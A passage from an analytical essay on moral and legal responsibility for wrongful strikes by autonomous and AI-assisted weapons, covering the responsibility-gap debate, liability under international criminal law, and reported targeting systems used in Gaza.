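2. When a fully autonomous weapon kills wrongly, the programmer is not that person.
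3. The commander is not that person either.
4. The machine can't be held responsible at all.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first premise on the respect he thinks an army owes even its enemies. In his view, the army must recognize that their lives matter enough for someone to be held responsible for taking them.

If the programmer warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, those who used it anyway took on the risk. The more the weapon's choices depend on its own experience, the less the programmer could have predicted them. Sparrow compares blaming the programmer for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. A commander who fires an ordinary shell is responsible for where it lands. But if the machine chooses its own targets, the commander no longer determines who dies, and Sparrow thinks it unfair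 to blame them for the machine's choice. The machine can't be held responsible either, because holding someone responsible involves being able to punish them, and a machine can't be punished if it can't suffer.

This argument is about machines far more independent than most current weapons. In the Jacobin interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow doubts that the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was fully autonomous, since people had chosen the propane tanks, the petrol station and the moment of launch. He also finds it hard to worry much about a mine that can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle. He still wants a ban, because he expects armed forces to give machines more and more targeting decisions. But for a munition that searches one crossroads for one kind of truck, he and Wood may disagree less about who is responsible than their conclusions suggest.

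### Replies to the argument

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reject the first premise. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), on lethal autonomous weapons systems, explains their view using a bridge. Engineers design it to withstand agreed conditions, and if it collapses under those, somebody has failed. But if a once-in-a-century storm brings it down, and building for such a storm would have cost far too much, perhaps nobody is responsible, and most people accept that. Simpson and Müller would likewise treat the remaining deaths from weapons as accidents if a force sets the tolerated failure rate as low as is technically feasible and reduces both the total risk and the risk to each person. Patrick Taylor Smith adds that human soldiers already cause deaths for which nobody can be held responsible, so these gaps are no special reason to ban robots.

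Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that this assumes someone can set a standard of reasonable care for AI, which is the point in dispute. Engineers broadly agree on such a standard for bridges.

Even an agreed standard might be hard to apply. Suppose a force tolerates one wrong attack in 1,000 missions, flies 1,000 missions and counts three. A weapon that exactly met the standard would produce three or more wrong attacks about 8 per cent of the time, so nobody could tell from the count whether these deaths were accidents or somebody's failure. The comparison with a bridge is also weak because people who drive over a bridge usually benefit from it and belong to the society that decided how strong it should be. A farmer living where a foreign army uses a weapon had no say in its failure rate and may gain nothing from its use.

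In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich reads Sparrow's argument as assuming that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. He rejects this assumption and argues that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. Oimann makes the related point that human subordinates also have some freedom in how they carry out orders, yet responsibility still passes up the chain of command.

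The comparison with subordinates does not fully hold when a machine does something its commander had good reason not to expect. If a soldier shoots a prisoner against orders, the soldier bears most of the blame, and the commander answers for having allowed it or failed to prevent it. In the machine's case, there is no soldier to bear that larger share. All forty commanders who launched the anti-tank weapon could have chosen not to, but that isn't enough to blame the one whose weapon killed a farmer.

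Miller (2025) argues that politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon they know, or should know, to be unpredictable are responsible for any unjust harm that results. Designers, programmers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information are jointly responsible with them. This is a good response to the excuse of having been only one of many, especially since, as Oimann points out, each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people become involved.

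Oimann objects to similar proposals, however, because a designer's failure to build a weapon carefully doesn't by itself establish blame for a death during its use. This duty and blame are harder to separate with autonomous weapons, because developers make some of the targeting decisions that users once made. Miller's proposal also depends on what people knew or should have known, so it may not cover a rare fault that good testing missed.

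Isaac Taylor considers groups instead, in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?* (2021). An organisation might be responsible even if every official in it acted reasonably. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, supports this idea by arguing that some formal organisations, including states, are moral agents. They can deliberate, assess their own reasons and act on the result, so others can assign them duties and blame them. A defence ministry that approved the weapon could then owe the farmer's family an answer even if no single official does.

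But a weapon usually involves a ministry, several companies and an army, which don't deliberate as one body. Philosophers disagree about whether such collectives are agents, and Oimann notes that Taylor calls groups "nonagential". If the group is an agent, others can make it pay money and change its rules. It is less clear whether that satisfies Sparrow's demand, because an organisation, like a machine, can't suffer.

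Few writers in this debate dispute the premise that machines can't be morally responsible. Miller holds that machines don't care about anything and can't respond to moral reasons as such. Erskine argues that current machines can't reflect on their own reasons, though she leaves open whether future ones might. She is more worried about "misplaced responsibility", which arises when people treat existing machines as moral agents and lose sight of their own duties.

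Lukas Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* challenges the whole argument by tracing any gap in responsibility to an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. The remedy is to deploy a system only when the force can show who is responsible for what. A commander who can't explain when and why a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate killing to it.

Filler's model is the sea captain who loses her command after a negligent collision, even though she was asleep in her cabin. She loses it because she should have built a crew able to act responsibly without her. That is fair if the crew was badly trained. But if a well-trained crew hit something because of a fault that nobody could have found, she would still lose her command under the same rule, without deserving to.

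### Four kinds of gap

These replies leave only the narrow case in which a careful force kills someone through a fault that nobody could reasonably have found. A gap in blame is one of four kinds of responsibility gap that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish, shown here with examples from targeting.

| Kind of gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | A weapon with a hidden fault kills a farmer although everyone took proper care |
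| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | The commander can't tell the family why the program took a combine harvester for a tank |
| Public accountability | An official explanation to a body that can ask questions and pass judgement | A parliamentary committee asks how the program works, and the contractor calls it a trade secret |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability and will to prevent harm beforehand | A lieutenant knows the law but gives way when a superior wants the weapon launched at once |

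These gaps have different causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another. Suppose the state makes a general answerable for every wrongful strike and dismisses him after the farmer's death. Someone has been punished, but the commander still can't explain the strike to the family. If engineers then make the program easier to understand, she can explain it, but the contractor may still refuse to answer the committee. Even if the contractor opens its files, the next lieutenant may be no better at resisting pressure.

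Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies produced gaps in blame long before AI. They criticise people who treat the gaps as unsolvable, people who dismiss them, and people who expect a single technical or legal fix.

Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, also proposes a combination of safeguards, including named people accountable for set tasks, audits with undisclosed tests, stricter conditions for some deployments than for others, and a NATO standard for evaluation. Chateigner considers how these would have affected eight cases from 1988 to 2025 and finds that each addresses some kind of failure but none is enough alone. The method is open to hindsight bias, because it is easier to design a safeguard for a known accident than for one that has not yet happened.

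### The wish to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argues that people strongly want to see wrongdoers suffer for the harm they cause. As robots cause more of the harm, there will often be nobody who deserves punishment, because the robot can't deserve it and the people behind it may not. Danaher calls this mismatch the retribution gap. One danger is that people will punish a scapegoat.

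Danaher has since argued that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome, and that people should occasionally hand a decision to a machine without trying to close the resulting gap. Filler's view of war conflicts with this. He regards guilt and hesitation as restraints on killing, and fears that a commander who feels absolved by a confidence score will lose them.

Filler's view seems safer for targeting, because an officer who feels responsible for a strike has a reason to look for a better time or a smaller bomb. But there is little evidence that feeling responsible makes people take more care. In two Belgian experiments by Salatino and colleagues, participants felt less responsible when they had AI advice. In one, their decisions in hard cases also shifted with the advice, but that doesn't show that they took less care because they felt less responsible.

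### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over. This protects the system's reputation. She borrowed the term from cars, whose crumple zones collapse in a crash and absorb the force that would otherwise reach the passengers.

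One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so pilots who rarely flew by hand at that height suddenly had to do so. They made serious errors, and public discussion focused more on those errors than on how automation had left the pilots short of practice and then returned control to them when the speed sensors were blocked.

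The veto arrangement at the crossroads could easily produce a military version of this. Suppose the weapon fires on the dairy lorry after twenty seconds. The log records that the operator didn't press the button, and it names no one else. It doesn't record who decided that twenty seconds was enough, who gave him a second screen to watch, or who knew that the software mixed up lorries. Filler describes how senior leaders can benefit from claiming that they lacked knowledge or control, which leaves more of the accountability with people at the bottom. The Navy's first account of the USS *John S. McCain* collision, which blamed the crew, fits this pattern.

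However, the nearest operator doesn't always take the blame. American investigators cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado. That was probably fairer to the crew, but an inquiry that only excuses the operators can leave nobody accountable for the training and rules that misled them.

Elish's cases are better evidence that the wrong person gets blamed than that responsibility disappears, although they are sometimes taken as proof that it does. If an operator takes blame that belongs to a designer or a commander, the designer or commander is still responsible.

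### How observers divide the blame

Experiments with invented cases give some idea of where the public is likely to place blame. *AI in the Sky* (2019), by Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz, reports three surveys about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. A human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone had to decide whether to launch the missile, which would endanger a child, or cancel the strike, which would risk a terrorist attack. Seventy-two per cent of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, and 51 per cent about the drone. Most of these people expected the same of the machines as of the pilot, and more than 80 per cent said that the missile should be launched.

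However, they assigned blame differently depending on who decided and what the decision was. Malle and colleagues think this is because people see a pilot as part of a chain of command that can justify the choice, and are less inclined to see a machine that way.

Many people, then, are willing to blame a machine that most philosophers think can't deserve blame, and this may benefit the people who use it. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart told 347 participants about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser. Participants were more likely to think the system knew of the risk when it seemed more capable, and those who thought so blamed it more. The results also suggest that participants blamed the human user less when the system was more sophisticated, which is close to what Erskine fears. A company that advertises its weapon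 as intelligent might unintentionally protect the commanders who launch it from blame.

Research on cars found the opposite pattern. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues (2020) described to participants cases in which a car controlled jointly by a person and a machine had killed a pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed whichever one had made an error, but when both had, they blamed the machine less. This supports Elish, because in many real accidents both the system and its supervisor have made mistakes.

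The results may be compatible. The person in the fertiliser story used a system that then acted, whereas the person in the car shared control and failed to prevent the death. If people judge weapons in the same way, they might be lenient towards a commander who launched a munition and harsh towards an operator who had twenty seconds to stop one, even though the commander had far more control. None of the three experiments tested this. They also gave participants a short story with settled facts, while a real inquiry first has to find out who made a mistake.

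### Whether "responsible AI" empties the word of meaning

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks much of the work on these problems neglects ethics. In *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz (2025) claims that ethics has "taken a leave of absence" from armed forces in which AI is becoming basic infrastructure. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), she discusses research on responsibility gaps, in which scholars and officials ask how to build responsibility into a design or turn a list of requirements into policy. She grants that this work is important but says it mostly concerns whether a system complies with the law, and lawful acts can still be unethical. She therefore argues that a label as elastic as "responsible AI" risks "hollowing out" ethical thought about war.

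Schwarz treats responsibility as a relation between people. She traces the word to the Latin for making a pledge in return, and takes it to mean answering to the people an action affects, as human beings and not as data points. She thinks the question to ask is whether present conduct is likely to lead to a more violent future.

The strike on the farmer illustrates her point. The force could meet every requirement, with a test certificate, a legal opinion, a named officer and a complete log on file, without anyone speaking to the family or asking whether it should send such weapons over farmland at all.

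The best reply is that people can't answer to a victim's family without knowing how the attack came about. If a widow asks why the weapon attacked her husband, someone has to know what it was set to detect, how well it had done in trials and who approved its use that night. That requires the records and named roles that Filler and Chateigner propose. Without them, even a remorseful officer can only say that she doesn't know. Procedures also work when people are too tired or frightened to reflect. People can design them without confusing them with ethics. Filler himself says that legal compliance is not enough and warns against mistaking certification for conscience.

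This answers the charge that compliance work must displace ethics, but not Schwarz's larger question. A force can keep excellent records of strikes that it should never have planned. If its leaders accept too many civilian deaths, a named officer can account for each strike in full and still have no authority to change how many deaths they accept.

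## Who can be held liable in law for a wrongful strike

People can owe a victim's family an explanation even when no court can make them give one. A person, company or state is legally liable only if a specific legal rule applies to them and some authority can enforce it. Governments have agreed that people remain responsible for the use of weapons, but this agreement does not create such a rule.

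### The principle that governments adopted

In 2019 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons adopted eleven guiding principles. One of them, quoted by the campaign group Article 36 (2019), is that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because accountability cannot pass to machines. PAX (2019), a Dutch peace organisation, notes that the same wording had appeared in a 2018 list of "possible" principles. According to SIPRI, the group then dropped the word "possible" and added a principle on how people and machines interact.

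Under the principle on human responsibility, no one can excuse a strike by blaming the machine, and states should keep people responsible throughout a weapon's life. The principle doesn't specify which people, what they must have done wrong, or who may try them. Similarly, a hospital might require every patient to have a responsible doctor, but that rule doesn't show that the doctor was negligent if a patient dies. A companion principle, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, calls for accountability "in accordance with applicable international law". Liability therefore depends on law that is mostly older than these weapons.

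### When the state is responsible

Suppose targeting software wrongly marks a farmhouse as a rocket store. A major approves a strike, and the bomb kills a family of six.

A state is responsible under international law if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. This does not require proof that a particular officer committed a crime. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that an attack becomes difficult to attribute to a state when a weapon acts unpredictably, without specific human direction. But Kuwali, in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, argues that a state answers for what its armed forces do even when a machine carries it out. Kuwali's view seems better, because soldiers deployed the weapon on the state's behalf. An attack with an artillery shell is likewise attributed to the state whose soldiers fired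 it, even if the shell veers off course.

The breach is usually harder to prove. If the major's staff did everything feasible to verify the farmhouse, they may have met the duty of precaution, and the state may owe the family nothing. If they relied on a five-week-old picture when a drone could have taken a new one, the state probably breached its duty.

Even then, the family may find no court that can decide its claim. A country's courts usually can't hear a claim against a foreign state over what its armed forces did in a war, and the evidence may be classified. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there over Flight 655, the airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down, and the two governments settled the case in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims but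 did not admit liability.

### One strike and four states of mind

Whether the major has committed a war crime depends heavily on what she knew and intended. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians. It is also a crime under the statute, but only in wars between states, to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. The court generally has jurisdiction only over crimes committed in a member state or by a member state's national. The United States, Russia, Israel and Iran are not members.

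In each row of the table, the major approves the same strike and the same six people die.

| State of mind | What the major knows and wants | Rome Statute | Other law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | She knows that only a family lives there and wants them dead | War crime | War crime |
| Knowledge that it will happen | She knows that only a family lives there and wishes them no harm, but she is one strike short of her quota | Very probably a war crime | War crime |
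| Conscious risk-taking | She sees that the picture is old and that washing is on the line, thinks there is one chance in three that only a family is there, and approves anyway | Usually not enough | Enough for the Yugoslavia tribunal and in some national law |
| Carelessness | She doesn't notice the date or the washing | Not enough | Usually no war crime, but possibly a disciplinary offence or manslaughter |

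Under the Rome Statute's general rule, a person intends a result if she is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The crime of attacking civilians may require more than this awareness, and Bo cites an early decision that required direct intent. The major's lawyer could argue that she was trying to meet a quota, not to kill civilians. This argument would probably fail, because someone who bombs a house that she knows contains only civilians has made them the object of her attack. If there had been a few rockets in the barn, the prosecutor would have to charge the other crime and show that she knew the deaths would be clearly excessive.

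Courts differ most on conscious risk-taking. A one-in-three chance is not knowledge that something will happen. But when the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić in 2003 over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo, it held that recklessness was enough for that crime and that negligence alone was not. Some national systems also treat knowingly accepting a serious risk as a form of intent. In any case, the major has ignored the rule that a house counts as civilian when there is doubt. Her state can be responsible for the strike even if the International Criminal Court could not convict her.

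Software makes this harder because it can spread the relevant knowledge among several people. An engineer may know that the program misidentifies barns as rocket stores, an analyst may know that the picture is old, and the major may know only that the screen shows "94 per cent". Together they know enough to stop the strike, but a criminal court judges each person on what that person knew and can't combine their knowledge to find that any one of them had a guilty mind.

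The opposite problem arises higher up the chain of command. Suppose a general orders 200 strikes from a list that he knows is wrong 5 per cent of the time. He should expect about ten wrong strikes, and the chance that there will be none is less than 1 in 20,000. He can be practically certain that some strikes will be wrong, even though each one is unlikely to be. A prosecutor could argue that this certainty counts as knowledge. The defence would answer that the general doesn't know which strikes are wrong and doesn't want any of them to be. No court appears to have settled this question for a software-generated list.

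### Honest mistakes before AI

Suppose instead that the major sincerely believes the farmhouse is full of rockets. Under the Rome Statute, a mistake about the facts excludes criminal responsibility if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. Her belief must be honest but need not be reasonable, although judges may doubt that she really held a very unreasonable one.

None of this depends on software. Bo quotes two of Heller's examples: a soldier who attacks a vehicle, genuinely believing it is an enemy tank, and a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. Neither is a crime if the soldier did not suspect that anything was wrong.

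In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building held by the Taliban. American investigators found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but the military said that this was not a war crime, because the errors were unintentional. It disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges.

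The law is lenient because soldiers have to act on incomplete information, and a court that convicted everyone who guessed wrong would often be punishing bad luck. But much of what critics call the accountability gap of autonomous weapons would exist even without such weapons.

Software could still enlarge the gap. A confidence score gives an officer a reason for her belief, so more mistakes may count as honest. An officer who never opens the picture can truthfully say that she saw no reason for doubt. A force can limit this by teaching officers where the program fails, because an officer who knows about the barns will find it harder to claim that she suspected nothing.

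### Why a weapon makes a poor subordinate

Command responsibility seems to offer a way round these problems. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for crimes committed by forces under her effective control if she knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit them, and she failed to take reasonable measures to prevent, stop or report them. "Should have known" is a lower standard than intent, which is the main reason writers want to apply the rule to autonomous weapons.

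The rule assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, but a weapon can't commit one because it can't intend anything. If the software misidentifies a farmhouse and nobody else acted criminally, there is no crime for the commander to have prevented. The duty to punish makes no sense either, because taking a faulty weapon out of service isn't punishment. Bo cites an article by the lawyer Alessandra Spadaro whose title, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, states this objection.

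The Lieber Institute argues that command responsibility fails when applied to autonomous weapons, but later recommends it as a key way to hold commanders accountable for these weapons. Both statements can be right only if the recommendation is a proposal to change the law. States could create an offence of deploying a weapon that the commander knew, or should have known, was likely to attack civilians. This would be a new rule about dangerous equipment and would need its own limits.

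Under the existing rule, a commander can still be liable for crimes committed by the people who work with the machine. If officers in a targeting cell approve strikes on houses that they know contain only families, and their colonel ignores it, the colonel can be liable. A commander can also be directly liable for her own decision, even if no subordinate committed a crime, as when she sends a weapon into a village because she knows it will attack the villagers.

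### Discipline, and claims against makers

Armed forces can punish carelessness that is not a war crime. Under American military law, for example, neglecting a duty can be an offence, and a commander may also reprimand an officer or remove her from her post. The force must show that she had a duty and failed to perform it. It could discipline the major for not checking the date if her orders required her to check, but not if she had followed a standing procedure that told staff to accept every score above 90. The organisation that carried out the strike also decides whether to discipline anyone, and the family has no part in that decision.

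Anyone suing the manufacturer would normally have to prove that the product was defective or the manufacturer negligent, and that this caused the deaths. Kuwali would hold manufacturers responsible for defects and inadequate safeguards, and programmers for intentionally designing software that foreseeably violates the law. The International Criminal Court could try a programmer but not a company, because it has jurisdiction only over people.

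Civil courts can hear claims against companies, but weapons makers have strong protection, at least in the United States. Relatives of Flight 655 passengers sued the American government and companies that had helped build Aegis, the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case without deciding whether the displays were defective. American law bars claims over the armed forces' combat activities in wartime, and the judges held that this also protected the companies. In 2015 Human Rights Watch expected that legal obstacles would let programmers, manufacturers, operators and commanders escape liability for fully autonomous weapons.

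### Heller's defence and Bo's reply

Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons wrongly compare them with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and always does what he means to do. Psychological research shows that bias, fear and tiredness badly distort people's decisions, especially in combat. Heller predicts that machines will eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. In his view, an accountability gap would count against the weapons only if it were larger than the one that exists when states use human soldiers alone.

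In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller argues that an autonomous weapon should be permitted in a given situation only if the state can show that it would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would. He expects weapons to meet this standard sooner in the air and at sea than in close fighting in cities, where they may never meet it. He also argues that much of the law suits machines because it depends on visible signs, such as a uniform or raised hands, but he accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

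Bo replied in the same journal in 2025 that armed forces mostly combine people and machines, so comparing the two misses how mistakes happen. A human error may be the inevitable result of earlier faults in the system. Bo also quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can believe that the fault lies elsewhere. For instance, a commander blames the intelligence, while the person who prepared the target blames pressure from the commander. Calling the strike a "mistake" can then hide a failure of the whole organisation.

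A hypothetical example shows what each side gets right. Suppose that soldiers in a campaign would wrongly kill 100 civilians, ten of them through recklessness that a court could punish. Machines would wrongly kill 40, and no court could punish anyone for those deaths. Using machines would cut the number of deaths that no court could punish from 90 to 40, so Heller's test favours them. Courts could no longer punish anyone for the wrongful deaths that remained, but 60 fewer civilians would be wrongly killed, which matters much more.

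The calculation works only if someone can attribute each death to either software error or human error. The farmhouse strike involved both, since the software mislabelled the house and the major approved the strike. Heller could respond by comparing soldiers who have the software with soldiers who don't. That would be a fair test, and his 2025 essay does treat the value of such software as an empirical question, but it requires a reliable count of wrong strikes for both groups. Bo points out that statistics on human errors in targeting are lacking, and Heller's answer relies largely on psychological studies and records of how accurately soldiers shoot.

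Bo wants lawyers to reconsider three basic parts of a war crime. The first is the criminal act, because it is unclear whether an attack that results from a system's failure counts as the commander's own act. The second is the mental element, which Bo expects to shift from intent towards knowledge and risk. The third is causation, which would depend on what developers and users could foresee. Bo also expects more cases about failing to act, since people increasingly supervise machines.

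A test based on foreseeable risk would make the major who saw the washing liable, and perhaps the general who knew the error rate. No one would be liable if careful testing had missed the fault. The test would also be hard to limit to software, because an artillery officer who fires on an uncertain target also takes a conscious risk. Cases about failing to act could raise the problem of the operator with twenty seconds to press a button again, unless courts also asked who set that time limit.

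As far as is publicly known, no court has ruled on an AI-assisted strike, so it is unclear how courts would handle these questions. Bo reported in 2025 that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled targeting system. An inquiry, such as the one into the school strike in Minab, can establish facts but can't convict anyone. Temple Law School's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* suggests that questions of individual and corporate accountability may develop faster than a treaty, as cases reach the courts.

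### The reasonable commander and the software

Lawyers usually judge proportionality by asking what a reasonable military commander would have decided in the same circumstances, with the information available at the time. In the policy note *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) describes this commander as trained and competent, and warns that software can change how such a person reasons.

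One danger is anchoring, in which the first number a person sees pulls later judgements towards it. Suppose the program forecasts two civilian deaths, and then a report arrives that a wedding party is gathering next door. A commander might raise the estimate to six, but might have said twenty without seeing the forecast first. Dorsey also fears that commanders who repeatedly accept the software's recommendations will lose practice at making these judgements. Another fear is that they will treat the forecast as the legal judgement itself.

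These risks are plausible, but Dorsey argues for them mainly from general research on how people think, without measuring commanders' decisions. Some of the note's claims about machines are also overstated. Dorsey claims that data processing leaves no room for uncertainty, but many programs output probabilities, and a commander can ignore uncertainty without a computer. Dorsey acknowledges that such tools can sometimes help protect civilians.

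The legal standard may shift as commanders come to depend on software. If every trained commander relies on the same program, a court may find that reliance reasonable, and it will be harder to blame any one of them for missing a fault that they all missed. A better approach might follow medicine, where a competent doctor may rely on a scan but is expected to know what that kind of scan tends to miss. A commander could likewise rely on a casualty forecast if she knew how old its population data were and whether they included visitors. If the program proved very accurate, she might also need a good reason to ignore its warning that a house was full of people.

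A clearly unreasonable decision could make the attack unlawful and the state responsible, but convicting the commander of a war crime under the Rome Statute would still require proof that they knew the harm would be clearly excessive.

### Reviews, logs and payment without fault

*The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* proposes asking whether a technology increases or reduces the degree to which anyone in an organisation will be held accountable. For judging a remedy, this question is more useful than asking whether it closes "the gap", because no single measure helps with every route to liability.

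A legal review before a weapon enters service can keep a bad one out, and it leaves a record of what the state knew. If reviewers wrote that the program confused barns with rocket stores, the state can hardly claim that it didn't foresee the strike on the farmhouse. This gives ministries a reason to test less, so that they have less to explain later. States could remove that incentive by treating a failure to test as a breach in itself. Kuwali wants officials to answer for failures in these reviews. Bo cites a suggestion by the lawyer Paola Gaeta that individual reviewers might even be criminally responsible for a serious failure. That could make reviewers more careful, or it could discourage people from taking the job.

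Logs help with proof. Blanchard and Bruun list audit trails among the measures that governments commonly accept, and the Lieber Institute notes that logs would let a court judge whether harm was foreseeable. For the farmhouse, a useful log would contain the picture and its date, the software version, any warnings on the screen and how long the major spent on the file. It would show what was in front of her but not what she noticed, which a court would need to know to tell conscious risk-taking from carelessness. A log also helps only people who have access to it, and a ministry may keep it secret.

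The American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposes a different remedy in *War Torts* (2022). A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. Under this scheme, states would have to pay for civilian harm they cause in war, whether or not the act was lawful. The family wouldn't need to prove what the major was thinking or how the software worked. They would have a claim even if the cause was a fault that nobody could have found, the case that every other route handles worst.

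They would still have to show whose bomb it was, which can be difficult in a town that two armies are shelling. States would also have to agree to the scheme and give up some of their immunity, which few are likely to do soon. Its effect on their behaviour would depend on how much they had to pay for each death. If a known fault will kill 30 more civilians and costs $5 million to repair, a state that pays $100,000 a death saves $2 million by leaving the fault alone, whereas one that pays $500,000 a death saves $10 million by fixing it. Payment by the state also can't replace a trial of the major if she knew that only a family lived in the farmhouse.

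## How choices about deployment worsen or restrain existing practice

The settings of targeting software, such as the score at which a program proposes a target, affect every strike in a given month, while a court that tries a wrongful strike looks at one officer and one bomb. People choose those settings, often in forces that had bad targeting habits long before they adopted the software.

Suppose that military staff have always treated any man who visits a rocket workshop as a fighter, although the workshop also repairs tractors. New software can affect this practice in three ways. It can *entrench* the practice by making it routine or giving it technical authority. An officer who would have questioned "he went to the workshop" may accept "fighter, 87 per cent", even if the score is based only on that visit. The software can *enlarge* the practice if the force applies the same poor standard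 more often, for instance because it can now track 5,000 visitors where analysts used to track 50. The software can also *restrain* the practice by making it harder to carry out, for instance by holding back every name supported only by a visit.

The same program could worsen or restrain existing practice, depending on at least six choices. Someone decides who counts as a target, and how high a score must be before the program nominates a person or a building. Someone also sets how many civilian deaths officers may accept and how long they have for review. Commanders decide how many targets they want each day and whether anyone records the harm afterwards.

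### Three systems in Gaza

The best-known dispute about these choices concerns Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Much of the public evidence comes from +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine that interviewed unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

Israel's Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings to bomb. The Conversation, drawing on +972, describes it as generating targets "almost automatically" and quotes a former intelligence officer who called it "a mass assassination factory". Israel had not hidden the system. Aviv Kochavi, who led the country's armed forces until January 2023, said that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in a day.

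Lavender, which proposes people as targets, reportedly used surveillance data to give almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. According to +972's *‘Lavender’*, published in April 2024, the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, along with their homes. A third system, Where's Daddy?, tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they went home, often to their families.

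An officer still had to approve each strike. Longreads (2024) quotes the magazine's report of a source who normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, long enough to check that the target was a man. At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 17 twelve-hour shifts. The check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but it would miss a man marked by mistake, such as a teacher.

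+972 also reported that the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred of the names and found about 90 per cent correct. The army therefore knew of an error rate of around 10 per cent when it stopped requiring a thorough check. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. Nobody outside the military knows how many of those people the army attacked.

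The magazine's sources said officers could accept the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 to kill a senior commander. In December 2024, after its own investigation, *The New York Times* described an order that let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. It found that the limit in earlier wars in Gaza had sometimes been five and had rarely reached ten.

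The Israeli military denied much of +972's account. It told the *Guardian* that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine every target independently. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military says that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions.

That position is compatible with much of what the officers described. A person who looks at a name for 20 seconds and approves it has made a decision, and the output was advisory in the sense that he could have refused. The accounts conflict mainly over whether analysts had to examine the evidence for each target. The military says its orders required this, while the officers say they did not have to do it in the first weeks. They could both be partly right if written orders required the examination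 but superiors accepted approvals without it. No independent body has published an examination of the software or its logs, which would show how long each officer had a file open.

Even if the officers' account is entirely accurate, the software did only part of what they describe.

| System | What it reportedly produced | What people reportedly decided |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel | Buildings to attack | Which kinds of building to attack, and how many a day |
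| Lavender | A score for each person | What score made someone a target, and that officers need not check the reasons |
| Where's Daddy? | An alert that a marked person had come home | To attack people at home |

Commanders, not any of the three systems, set the limit on civilian deaths, and they could have kept the pre-war limit while using the same software. Bombing homes was not new either. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem investigated 70 strikes from the 2014 war that hit homes and killed 606 people in total. Lavender and Where's Daddy? seem mainly to have expanded this practice by supplying far more names and alerting the air force when each person was home.

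There is also some evidence of entrenchment. One officer, whom Common Dreams quotes from the +972 report, said that he and his colleagues did checks at first but later relied on the machine and confirmed only that the target was a man. A loose definition of a militant may have become part of the software. A source told +972 that the people who trained Lavender used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in their examples, which an officer who saw only the score could not have known.

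### A model of wrongful strikes

A simple model shows how much each choice can matter:

wrongful strikes = nominations × share that are wrong × share of those errors that review misses

Suppose a program nominates 1,000 people a month and 10 per cent of them are civilians. Review catches 70 of these 100 errors, so the force carries out 30 wrongful strikes. It also attacks the 900 people whom the program nominated correctly. Any strike may kill bystanders as well, so:

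civilian deaths = wrongful strikes + (all strikes × bystanders killed per strike)

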